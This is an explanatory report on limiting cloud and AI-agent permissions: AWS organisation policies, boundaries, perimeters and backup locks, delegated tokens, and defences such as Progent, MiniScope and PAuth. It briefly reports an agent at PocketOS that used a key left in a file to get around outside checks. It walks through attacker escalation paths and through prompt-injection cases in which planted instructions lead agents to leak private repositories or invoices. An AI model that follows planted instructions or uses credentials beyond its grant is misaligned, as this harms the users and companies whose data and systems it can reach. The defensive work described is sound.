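Most published figures on excess permissions come from companies that sell products to reduce them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Veza, which sells identity-management software, puts dormant accounts at 38% and identities with no owner at 8%. A dormant account has the same blast radius as an active one with the same permissions, and removing it is less likely to break anything.

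AI services raise the same problem. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that in 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could take on at least one role with seriously excessive permissions. The figure doesn't show how common such roles are.

Parkinson and colleagues give an example of how excess permissions arise. A coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token can have about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, so the user has a reason to keep the broad token.

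The 1% figure is less alarming than it looks. AWS has more than 14,000 operations, and an administrator role permits nearly all of them, so an administrator who used 140 would be using about 1%. A few such roles could dominate an average. Some unused permissions are also kept for emergencies or yearly jobs.

The number of permissions a role has is a poor guide to its reach. If the retailer removed every permission that its deploy role hadn't used in the past year, the list might shrink by 99%. But if the role creates other roles as part of its daily work, it would keep the permission to do so and could still reach all 40 stores.

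## Limiting damage with cloud accounts, policies and backups

Deleting unused permissions would not reduce what the deploy role can access, so the retailer also needs limits set outside the role, which are harder for an intruder to remove.

The UNC6426 intrusion is a good test of these limits because the group turned a pipeline's deployment role into administrator access, then copied files and destroyed production machines and databases. No limit inside AWS would have prevented the group from publishing the company's code, because it used stolen GitHub access to do so.

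### Separate accounts

The outermost limit on damage is the cloud account. AWS describes an account as an isolation boundary, because principals in one account have no access to another unless someone explicitly allows it. AWS charges for the resources a company uses, not for accounts, and some organisations have thousands. A company can therefore keep testing, production, logs and backups in separate accounts, so that an administrator of one has no access to the others by default.

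UNC6426's administrator role controlled the account where CloudFormation created it. If the company had kept its customer files in a second account with its own deployment role, the intruder could not have reached them as easily. But the intruder would still have destroyed everything in the first account, and separate accounts would not have helped if one stolen identity could start both accounts' pipelines.

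Google Cloud uses projects for this purpose and Azure uses subscriptions. A company can arrange either in a tree, and a permission granted on one branch applies to everything below it. A retailer could therefore spread its stores over four projects or subscriptions and still give one deploy identity access to all of them with a single grant at the top. On AWS, a policy attached to a branch can only take permissions away.

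### Services that reconnect separated accounts

Separating cloud resources fails to limit damage when one identity can access them all. The AWS key stolen from the European Commission could have given the attackers access to the Commission's other accounts, though they apparently did not use it for that.

Google Cloud describes a 2025 theft from a cryptocurrency organisation in which attackers exploited a shared identity. Google believes with moderate confidence that the attackers were UNC4899, a group backed by North Korea. The organisation ran its software on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Administrators divide a Kubernetes cluster into namespaces to keep teams and applications apart.

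The intruders got in through a developer's workstation and changed the settings of the company's pipeline software so that it wrote its access tokens to the logs. One token belonged to a powerful service account that worked across namespaces, so the divisions between namespaces did not stop the intruders. They then found a database password in a program's settings, reset the passwords of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars.

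A company can let certain AWS services work across all its accounts, each through a service-linked role that AWS defines for that service's use. Someone who takes over the account that manages such a service may be able to use its functions in all of those accounts. AWS notes that after this access is turned off, a service can keep working in older accounts until it has finished cleaning up.

### Organisation-wide policies

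AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation under one management account. Administrators there can attach two kinds of policy to the other accounts, called member accounts. A service control policy (SCP) limits what principals in those accounts can do. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone, including an outsider, can do to the data and other resources in those accounts.

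A service control policy (SCP) does not grant any access. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP restricts every user and role in a member account, including the root user, even if the account's administrator has attached a policy that allows everything.

An SCP that let only one closely guarded role create roles or attach policies could have stopped UNC6426 from creating its administrator role. AWS would have refused the request from CloudFormation, whatever the deployment role's own permissions. Forbidding only the ready-made AdministratorAccess policy would not have been enough, because the intruder could have written an identical policy under another name.

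The group would still have had the deployment role, and could have damaged anything that role could update. The company could have limited this with a second SCP that forbade deleting production databases, though this would have made retiring one more awkward.

Google Cloud's organisation policies restrict how customers can configure resources, for example by banning machines with public internet addresses. Some of these restrictions are on by default for new customers. A smaller share of incidents began with a misconfiguration in late 2025, and Google Cloud suggests this is because automated guardrails are making configuration errors harder to exploit.

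That share, like the one for weak credentials, fell because incidents involving software flaws surged. The estimated number of misconfiguration cases rose from 10 to 17, though guardrails may have prevented others.

### How the layers combine

On AWS, an action must be allowed by every layer that applies and denied by none. As a formula, where ∪ means "allowed by either" and ∩ means "allowed by both":

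effective permissions = (role's policies ∪ resource's policy) ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation policies, minus every explicit denial

The boundary caps what a role can ever do, and the session policy limits one set of temporary credentials. Both are optional, and a missing layer imposes no limit. The table applies the rule to a role whose own policy allows everything.

| Layer | Read an invoice | Delete a database | Create a role |
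|---|---|---|---|
| Role's own policy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Boundary | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Organisation policy | Allowed | Explicitly denied | Allowed |
| Result | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The rule is a simplification, and the exceptions matter to anyone relying on it:

- Neither SCPs nor RCPs bind the management account. An intruder there faces none of the organisation's limits and can remove them for everyone else, so a company has good reason to run no ordinary programs in it.
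- Neither kind binds service-linked roles.
- An SCP doesn't bind outsiders. If a storage bucket's policy admits someone from another company, only an RCP or the bucket's own policy can restrict that person.
- RCPs cover only some services. The list in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* includes file storage, encryption keys and stored secrets, but not virtual machines or the main database service, Amazon RDS.
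- Within one account, a resource's policy can get around a boundary. According to AWS (2025), a resource policy that names a particular user or role session grants access even if the boundary doesn't mention the action. An explicit denial in the boundary would still block it.

Because of the last exception, a company that wants to keep a role away from its payment data should explicitly deny that access instead of just leaving it off the list.

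### Caps on new roles

In AWS, a permissions boundary caps what a role or user can do. Its main use is to let someone create identities without letting them create an administrator. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator named María allows her colleague Zhang to create users only if he attaches a boundary she has written. AWS refuses his first request because he forgets the boundary, then accepts the request when he includes it.

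The new user, Nikhil, receives a policy that grants full control over identities, but he can't create users or edit policies because the boundary doesn't allow it. Other rules stop Zhang from editing María's boundary or removing it from anyone.

The same method works for pipelines. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a set-up where developers can create roles through CloudFormation only if the role's name starts with a specified prefix, and a boundary stops them from escalating their privileges.

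With this in place, UNC6426's first template would have failed. The group might have worked out why and added the required boundary, but its new administrator role could then have done only what the boundary allowed.

The company's remaining losses would have depended on how much access the boundary allowed. One boundary usually has to cover every program a pipeline deploys. If each of the retailer's 40 data stores serves at least one of those programs, the boundary would have to allow access to all 40, and the intruder could copy everything.

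AWS makes a related point with the example of Zhang, who can create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself. A deploy role's blast radius therefore includes whatever the boundary permits, even if the role's own policy is much narrower. The retailer could reduce this radius by giving each application its own pipeline and boundary, but that would take more work to maintain.

### Are stack updates safer than stack creation?

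Google Cloud advises letting a pipeline update stacks but not create them. That restriction would have blocked the request UNC6426 made, but the group could have got the same result by updating an existing stack.

According to AWS's *UpdateStack*, a caller updating a stack can submit a complete new template, with the same acknowledgement that it will create roles. UNC6426 could instead have added an administrator role to an existing stack's template and submitted that.

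Whether AWS would have carried out the update depends on whose permissions CloudFormation uses. If a company has attached a service role to the stack, CloudFormation uses that role for every operation on the stack. Otherwise, it uses the caller's permissions.

AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that anyone who can operate a stack can use its service role, even without permission to pass that role to CloudFormation, and that nobody can remove the role from the stack once the stack exists. The table shows what would happen if an intruder tried to add an administrator role.

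| What the deploy role can do | Existing stack with no service role | Existing stack whose service role can create roles |
|---|---|---|
| Update stacks and create roles | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Update stacks but not create roles | Fails | Succeeds |
| Create stacks, but not update them, create roles or assign service roles | Fails | Fails |

The last row shows that permission to create stacks can be less dangerous than permission to update them. A new stack without a service role has only the caller's permissions, while an update can use the permissions of a service role that someone attached to the stack years ago. Google's advice helps most when the deploy role can assign a powerful service role to a new stack and the existing stacks have weaker ones. Its other recommendation, to remove the permanent right to create roles, helps more, but only if the company also restricts the service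 roles.

AWS lets a company allow updates only when the template comes from a particular storage location. If the pipeline can read that location but not write to it, an intruder who controls the pipeline can't supply a template. Someone else then has to review and upload each template, which makes the pipeline less convenient. A company can also require callers to list the resource types in the template and refuse any list that includes roles, users or policies.

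Even a pipeline that can't add identities can do harm through the stacks it maintains. UNC6426 could have changed the code of a program that reads customer files to send them elsewhere, or submitted a template without the database, which would normally lead CloudFormation to delete the database. A stack policy can protect chosen resources from updates, but a caller with the right permission can temporarily replace that policy in the update request.

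### Session limits and approval

When a program takes on a role, it can include a session policy that narrows the credentials it receives. This is useful when a trusted program hands its credentials to a less trusted one. It would not have hindered UNC6426, because the group ran the pipeline that requested the credentials and could have left the policy out.

With temporary elevation, the deploy role has no permanent right to create roles. When a release needs a new role, the pipeline asks for the permission, a second person approves the request, and the permission expires after a set time. Microsoft offers this for people through Privileged Identity Management, and Google Cloud has a similar service called Privileged Access Manager.

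Google says that if the deployment role had lacked permanent permission to create administrator roles, the path of the attacker, UNC6426, would have been "significantly delayed or blocked entirely". The outcome would have depended on where the company approved requests for that permission. UNC6426 held an employee's GitHub token and a GitHub service account, so it might have been able to approve its own request if approvals were handled on GitHub. A separate approval system with its own login would have been safer.

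The approver also has to read the request. Suppose the retailer makes 100 releases a week and two of them add a role. If only those two needed approval, the approver would have time to check what each role can do. An approver who had to review all 100 would probably start approving them without looking.

Approval would not have protected anything the deployment role could reach without it. An intruder could also act during each approved period, because a second pipeline run could use the same permission until it expires.

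### Perimeters around data

A data perimeter restricts access to data even for identities that have permission to use it. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines it as allowing only trusted identities to access trusted resources from expected networks. Google Cloud's equivalent, VPC Service Controls, blocks requests that cross a boundary around a group of projects.

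Google says that a perimeter would have stopped both the pipeline's role and the new administrator role from copying data or terminating machines. On AWS, this is true of the copying if the intruders worked from their own computers. A resource control policy (RCP) can block any request from outside the company's networks to read stored files, and an administrator of one account can't remove it. The same kind of policy could have stopped the intruders from decrypting the application keys.

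The claim is weaker for the destruction. RCPs don't cover virtual machines or the main database service, so the company would have needed an SCP that applied to its own identities. AWS warns that a broad network limit of this kind can break AWS services that act for the customer from AWS's own networks. It recommends applying the limit only to high-risk identities that the company has tagged. UNC6426's administrator role was new and would probably not have had the tag.

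A network limit would not have prevented the group from creating that role either. When CloudFormation carries out a template, its requests come from an AWS network. AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation* explains that these requests are marked as made by an AWS service on a customer's behalf, and network perimeters usually exempt requests with that mark.

The company could have tried to block the pipeline's original request instead, but pipelines on GitHub's standard machines run outside the customer's network. A rule strict enough to stop the intruder would also have blocked legitimate releases, unless the company ran its pipelines on its own machines.

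A determined intruder with administrator access can also work around a perimeter. The intruder could start a machine inside the company's network and send requests from there, or copy a database by making a snapshot and sharing it with an outside account. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* explains that a condition on who owns the resource doesn't catch this sharing, because the snapshot still belongs to the company and only its sharing settings name the outside account. It suggests using an SCP to forbid sharing except by a privileged principal.

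Database logins are another gap. A program can connect directly to an RDS database using a database password, which IAM doesn't check, so firewalls have to restrict those connections.

A perimeter would therefore have forced UNC6426 to take several extra steps before it could copy the files. The delay might have mattered, because the company removed the group quickly once it detected the activity.

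### Deletion protection and backups

AWS customers can turn on deletion protection for databases and virtual machines. This prevents accidents like the one at PocketOS, where a single request deleted a volume, but an administrator can turn the protection off and then delete the resource. An administrator can also delete backups in the same account unless the company locks them.

AWS's backup service stores copies in vaults, and a vault lock can prevent anyone from deleting them early. In governance mode, anyone with a particular permission can remove the lock at any time, according to AWS. In compliance mode, AWS says that once a grace period has passed, nobody, including the account's root user and AWS itself, can remove the lock while the vault still contains backups. The grace period is at least 72 hours, according to AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration*, and an administrator can still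 delete the lock during it.

A backup vault locked in compliance mode before the attack would have let UNC6426's victim restore its databases, losing only the data added since the last backup. If backups ran every night, that would be at most a day's worth. Restoring the databases would not have undone the exposure of the copied files or the decrypted keys.

An intruder can also defeat a locked vault by turning off the job that makes new backups and waiting for the existing ones to expire. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices that the job has stopped, it will have none left after a month, and spies often go unnoticed for longer than that. The retailer should therefore treat a missed backup as a possible sign of an attack.

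A second copy in an account with different administrators protects against more than a lock does, including mistakes in the lock's settings. But if the same people sign in to both accounts in the same way, a thief who takes over one of their logins can reach both copies.

Permanent locks can also be expensive. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer asked how to delete a backup they had accidentally stored with unlimited retention in a vault locked in compliance mode. The reply was that nobody could delete it, not even AWS, so the customer would presumably have to keep paying to store it.

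### Which limits survive an account administrator

A company should know which limits would still work once an intruder has become an administrator, as UNC6426 did. The table covers an intruder who fully controls one member account but has no access to the management account.

| Limit | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Yes | Other accounts remain closed unless they trust this one |
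| Organisation policies | Yes | Only the management account, or an account it has authorised, can change them |
| Perimeter set by organisation policy | Partly | The intruder can't remove it but may be able to work from inside it |
| Perimeter set in a bucket's own policy | No | An administrator can edit the policy |
| Permissions boundary | Not by itself | An administrator without a boundary can remove other roles' boundaries |
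| Role permissions and session limits | No | The intruder can create a new role without them |
| Approval for extra permissions | No | The intruder already has the permissions |
| Deletion protection and governance-mode locks | No | An administrator can turn them off |
| Compliance-mode lock | Yes, after the grace period | Nobody can remove it |
| Backups in another account | Yes | The intruder has no access to that account |

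A company can strengthen the weaker limits by enforcing them at the organisation level. For example, an SCP can stop everyone in the account, including administrators, from creating a role without a boundary or removing an existing boundary.

Organisation policies stop applying to an account if it leaves the organisation. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes an SCP that prevents users from closing the account, taking it out of the organisation or accepting an invitation to join another.

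The limits that don't survive are still worth having, since they make it harder to become an administrator in the first place.

### Broken systems, exceptions and emergency access

The limits that are hardest for an intruder to remove can also do the most damage if a company misconfigures them. Every account starts with a service control policy (SCP) called FullAWSAccess, which allows everything. If an administrator removes it without replacing it, every action in the affected member accounts fails. AWS strongly recommends testing a new SCP on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation.

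Mistakes can also remove protection. If someone turns off SCPs for the organisation, AWS detaches all of them from every account. Turning them back on restores only FullAWSAccess, so administrators have to reattach the rest by hand. Until they do, every account runs without its SCP limits, and nothing appears broken.

Perimeters tend to accumulate exceptions. The first sample policy in AWS's guide to network perimeters allows requests from the company's office addresses, its private cloud networks and AWS services. A longer version adds roles with an exemption tag and the accounts of trusted partners. Each exception has a good reason, but it also gives an attacker another way in.

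An administrator could add the exemption tag to the role they are using, so AWS advises protecting the tag with another policy. Long lists of exceptions can also exceed the SCP size limit, which counts every character, including spaces.

Splitting systems into many accounts means more roles, network connections and bills to manage, and AWS says this often requires automation. The automation needs access to all the accounts, so it becomes another shared identity that links them again.

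Companies also need a way in when a limit goes wrong or the login system fails. An SCP that locks everyone out of a member account also locks out its root user, so only someone who can change organisation policies can fix it. Many companies keep an emergency identity that is exempt from the usual approval and network rules. A thief who obtained it could bypass most of the limits described here. But nobody uses it in normal work, so the company can set an alert for any use of it, as it would for a decoy key.

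## Limiting what an AI agent may do on someone's behalf

Organisation policies and locked backups limit damage across a whole cloud account, but they apply equally to an agent that reads invoices to check them and one that reads them to send them to a stranger. To block only the second, a company has to tie the agent's permissions to the person it is working for and the task it is doing.

### Borrowed logins, standing accounts and delegated tokens

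The quickest way to give an agent access is to run it under an employee's login. If Dana works in the retailer's accounts department, an agent in her session can read, edit and approve whatever she can. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that companies can tolerate broad access for employees because other controls also apply, such as professional judgement, supervision, second signatures and the prospect of dismissal. A company can build some of these into software, for instance by requiring independent approval. But the prospect of dismissal does not deter an agent, and nobody can count on it to recognise unusual circumstances and hold back.

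Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on an agent that was using its user's login. An instruction planted in a public code repository led the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user's token gave the agent access to both the public and the private repositories.

A company can instead give the agent its own account with standing permissions. Administrators can then see what the agent did and cut it off without locking out Dana. But the account has to serve everyone who uses the agent. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the usual result, a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool the agent might need for any task.

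With a standing account, the agent can also become a confused deputy for the company's own staff. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks the insider's permissions.

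Under delegation, the agent receives a token for one job. The token identifies the person and the agent, and specifies the permitted actions and an expiry time. *Task-Based Authorization*, from the documentation for the authorisation tool OpenFGA, describes agents that start with no permissions. A company might let such an agent create a ticket in one named project but not in others.

Delegation fits some agents better than others. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, written for Cloudflare, distinguishes an agent run that ends when its task does from a long-lived service that handles many tasks and moves data far faster than a person. The service still needs its own identity, but it can request a separate token for each task.

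### A delegated request, step by step

OAuth has an extension for this purpose called token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020. A program presents the tokens it already holds to a token server and receives a new one with different limits. The retailer could use it as follows:

1. Dana signs in, and the company's login service issues a token that identifies her.
2. She asks the agent to check the day's supplier emails against the orders and draft replies.
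3. The software that runs the agent sends the token server Dana's token, the agent's own token and a list of the permissions the task needs.
4. The token server issues a new token that names both Dana and the agent and allows only what all three inputs permit.
5. The agent's software attaches this token to each request. The invoice service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted actions before it answers, and records both names.
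6. The agent passes the job of adding up the invoices to a second agent. Its software first exchanges the token for a narrower one.
7. Both tokens expire.

Step 4 is an intersection:

token's permissions = Dana's permissions ∩ the agent's maximum ∩ the task's needs

The table shows what each participant might end up with.

| | Dana | Agent's token | Second agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Read, edit and approve all | Read today's | Read today's |
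| Email | Read and send | Read today's supplier emails, save drafts | None |
| Orders | Read and edit | Read | None |
| Lifetime | Until she changes jobs | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

If A₀ is the set of actions the user may take and Aₙ is the set allowed after the nth hand-off, the rule for delegation is:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Each token's permissions must fall within those of the token it came from, and it must expire no later than that token. If a planted email misleads the second agent, the agent can't send messages, because no one gave it that permission. Surapani and colleagues treat this narrowing as a mark of a well-formed system. The OAuth extension does not enforce it, so the token server's owner has to write the rule for what a new token may contain.

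The list of needs in step 3 must not come from text that an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before the agent reads any code or tool output, CapScope's software uses a prediction of what the task will need to set a limit on authority for the whole task. When the agent delegates work, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should have, but the software grants only authority within that limit.

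Narrowing each token's permissions does not limit what several tokens can do together. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to £500 and creates five sub-agents, each with the same limit. Together they could refund £2,500 without any token breaking the rule. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. Parkinson and colleagues suggest charging all the sub-agents' refunds to one shared budget.

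### Why the checks sit outside the model

A developer can write "never send invoices outside the company" in the agent's instructions, but a planted email may override them. Ordinary software can check the tool and arguments of each call against a rule, and it reaches the same result whatever the model has read.

Many agents lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether each call is authorised, given its actual arguments, before running it. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any amount to anyone unless the developer adds a check or the payment service refuses.

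The timing of the check matters too. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should need a fresh check for each use.

Shajari describes a trading agent with permission to place a share order. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. His system numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects orders approved under an earlier version. He tested it in one simulated trading environment, which shows that the method can be built but not how much harm it would prevent elsewhere.

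*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) compares simple safeguards in four scenarios. Without them, agents behaved unsafely in 40% to 100% of runs. In three scenarios, measures such as a list of permitted tools eliminated the unsafe behaviour. In the fourth, the safeguard cut the share of runs in which agents followed planted instructions from 90% to about 50%. Planted instructions were hard to tell from legitimate content.

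In that experiment, filtering content added about 54 minutes of running time because agents kept retrying, while the list of permitted tools added 36 seconds. Checking calls against a policy saved more than three minutes because agents tried fewer tools. Task success fell only in the scenario with the tightest list of tools, where it dropped by 10%.

An outside check works only if the agent can't bypass it, for example by using a key left in a file, as the agent at PocketOS did. So the company has to keep real credentials out of the agent's reach. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however sophisticated its reasoning.

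### Systems that write the rules for each task

Nobody at the retailer could write a separate policy for every request Dana might make, so researchers have built systems that do it automatically.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's request and list the tools and arguments the task needs, such as sending chat messages only to one named colleague. Software then blocks any call not on the list. The model may revise the list as the agent learns more, but a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, first checks whether the revision would allow anything new. If it would, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once.

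Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to act as the agent and to write the rules. To imitate a careless user, they approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, which covers banking, chat, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in ASB, the other benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded in ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones.

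GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist planted instructions better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent still cut the success rate by more than 90%, but a company with a strong model would gain less from it because fewer attacks succeed in the first place.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that a planted instruction in a tool's output could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver partly addresses this by identifying every change that widens the agent's permissions, but someone then has to refuse the bad ones.

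*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses an agent's permissions itself rather than trusting a language model to do so. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into OAuth scopes, which are named permissions that a user can grant to an application. MiniScope uses the documentation to work out which scopes are broader than others, then picks the set that covers every step of the agent's plan while allowing as few operations as possible. The user can grant a new scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and attaches them only to calls that pass its check.

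Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests to ten real applications. It added 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to tasks that took three to five seconds, not counting the user's time to answer. Asking a language model to choose the scopes took much longer, and GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more operations than necessary. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

Researchers compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connecting to outside services with what their advertised features needed. Six connections requested more permissions than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, offered only email reading, but its permissions covered 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, when 32 would have been enough.

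Two sets of permissions may each be minimal for a task without either containing the other, and a user might care a great deal which one the agent gets. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope chooses between such options with a cost formula and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

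Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) report that *AgenTRIM*, which filters an agent's tools again at each step and checks every call, substantially reduced successful attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance high.

### Permissions coarser than the task

An OAuth scope names a type of action but not its details. If Dana asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, her bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes can't fix this, because the bank would need one for every combination of amount and recipient, and some amounts are unknown until the agent has done part of the work. A spending limit doesn't express the request either, because a $500 cap would let the agent pay $499 when Dana had asked for $100.

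The PAuth system has each service work out from the user's signed request which calls to expect. Suppose Dana asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program, and ordinary software derives the expected transfer from the program. When the agent looks up the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that the agent can't forge. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is above $1,000 and calculates a payment of $300. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks Dana before making any payment.

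Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked for the user's approval. It also asked for approval in 29 of the 100 legitimate tasks because the requests left details open, such as which channels were "the necessary channels" for a new colleague. After the researchers added the missing details to the requests, all 100 tasks went through.

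The researchers wrote the 634 calls themselves, so the test doesn't show how well PAuth resists attackers who try to get a misleading request approved. Such attacks are a risk because PAuth depends on the user reading each request carefully before signing it. If the agent fills in a missing address from a file that an attacker has edited, Dana has to notice. Every participating service must also run a language model and receive the text of the request.

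| System | Test | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate work | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB, with GPT-4o | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Similar task completion | 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo widened permissions and needed approval |
| MiniScope | Artificial requests to ten real applications | Not tested | Users confirm 18% to 60% of requests in a Gmail simulation | 1% to 6% more time |
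| PAuth | 100 tasks and 634 scripted off-task calls | All 634 stopped | 29 tasks needed approval as first worded, none after rewording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for the language model |

The rows are not a ranking, because the teams used different tests and measured different things.

### Harmful actions within the permissions

Suppose Dana asks her agent to answer suppliers' questions and attach invoices on request. A planted email could request another supplier's invoices, and the agent could send them using the permissions it already had. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope gives no protection when an attacker changes the arguments of a permitted call. Progent could block the message if its rules specified the recipient. PAuth would prompt Dana, since her request didn't specify who should receive which invoices.

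Another approach restricts combinations of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. The retailer's email agent combines all three. Under the rule, it could read emails and invoices and draft a reply, but a person or a separate process would have to send it. The restriction lasts for the whole session even if the agent gives up its access to invoices, because their contents remain in the model's working text.

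This rule is one part of a proposal that they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others from a range its owner has approved. Each loan is short, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. It also draws on a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the price before it chooses an action. The price is multiplied by:

s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

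Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Permissions cost 1.5 times the base price if the session has one of the three elements, and three times the base price if it has two. The system always refuses the third.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated attack but have not run an experiment. An attacker plants an instruction for a coding agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. In this example, the budget only limits how much the agent can read, while the rule on combinations stops it from publishing anything. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner grants an exception.

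The prices would help only if they affected agents' choices. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases. It is unclear whether showing agents a price would change that.

### Approval fatigue

Several of these systems ask the user when their rules don't settle whether to allow an action. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

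Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the approvals don't prove that the users were careless. It would be more useful to know how often people approve harmful requests, and Parkinson and colleagues propose studies to measure this. But constantly approving requests is poor practice for spotting a harmful one. If a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful one appears about once every 100 days.

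People also avoid the prompts by switching on automatic approval, as users had in perhaps half of Adversa AI's cases. Sharma and colleagues argue that users do this because they can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls.

One remedy is to ask the user less often. In AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed a human decision. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every update that widened them, though reviewers in a test may be more attentive than someone trying to finish a job. MiniScope's simulated Gmail users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of their requests, which would mean one to three prompts a day for someone who makes 500 requests in three months. A user who always chooses "always allow" would see far fewer prompts, but would gradually recreate a standing account with broad permissions.

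Parkinson and colleagues recommend grouping related requests for access, so that an owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a routine summary instead of 22 ordinary-looking prompts. They would also build the explanation in the prompt from facts held by the system that issues the permissions, because the agent's account of why it needs access may repeat what an attacker planted.

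### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance that is more cautious than most of the research. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, they suggest first considering whether a simpler tool would do or whether the process is needed at all.

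The agencies group the dangers into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (the way connected agents and tools affect one another) and accountability. They put privilege first because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. Their main example is a purchasing agent with access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it launches the agent, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, and in the logs this looks like a trusted agent doing its job.

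They also warn about smaller cases of excess access, such as a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of just its user's, and about keys that several agents share or that never change.

To limit these risks, the agencies recommend that companies:

- give each agent its own identity and keys, and refuse access to any agent missing from a central register
- issue credentials that expire when the job ends, and require fresh proof of identity before each privileged action
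- prevent agents from changing their own permissions, or from delegating without an expiry time and a record of the chain
- let the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it
- introduce agents in stages, and widen their access only as evaluations support it.

Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The guidance is based on expert judgement and hypothetical scenarios, and doesn't measure how much each control helps or what it costs.

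The agencies' main advice is to give agents only low-risk work, but they also seem to expect companies to go further, since they describe approval procedures for resetting systems and deleting critical records.

### What tight limits cost

The main objection to limiting an agent is that it is useful because nobody has to plan its steps in advance. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines how developers of AI agents deal with risk. They commonly reduce the agent's freedom, for instance by giving it tools with narrow purposes. One developer's agent had become a "predefined workflow". Such a workflow is easier to secure, but it is close to the ordinary automation that agents were meant to improve on.

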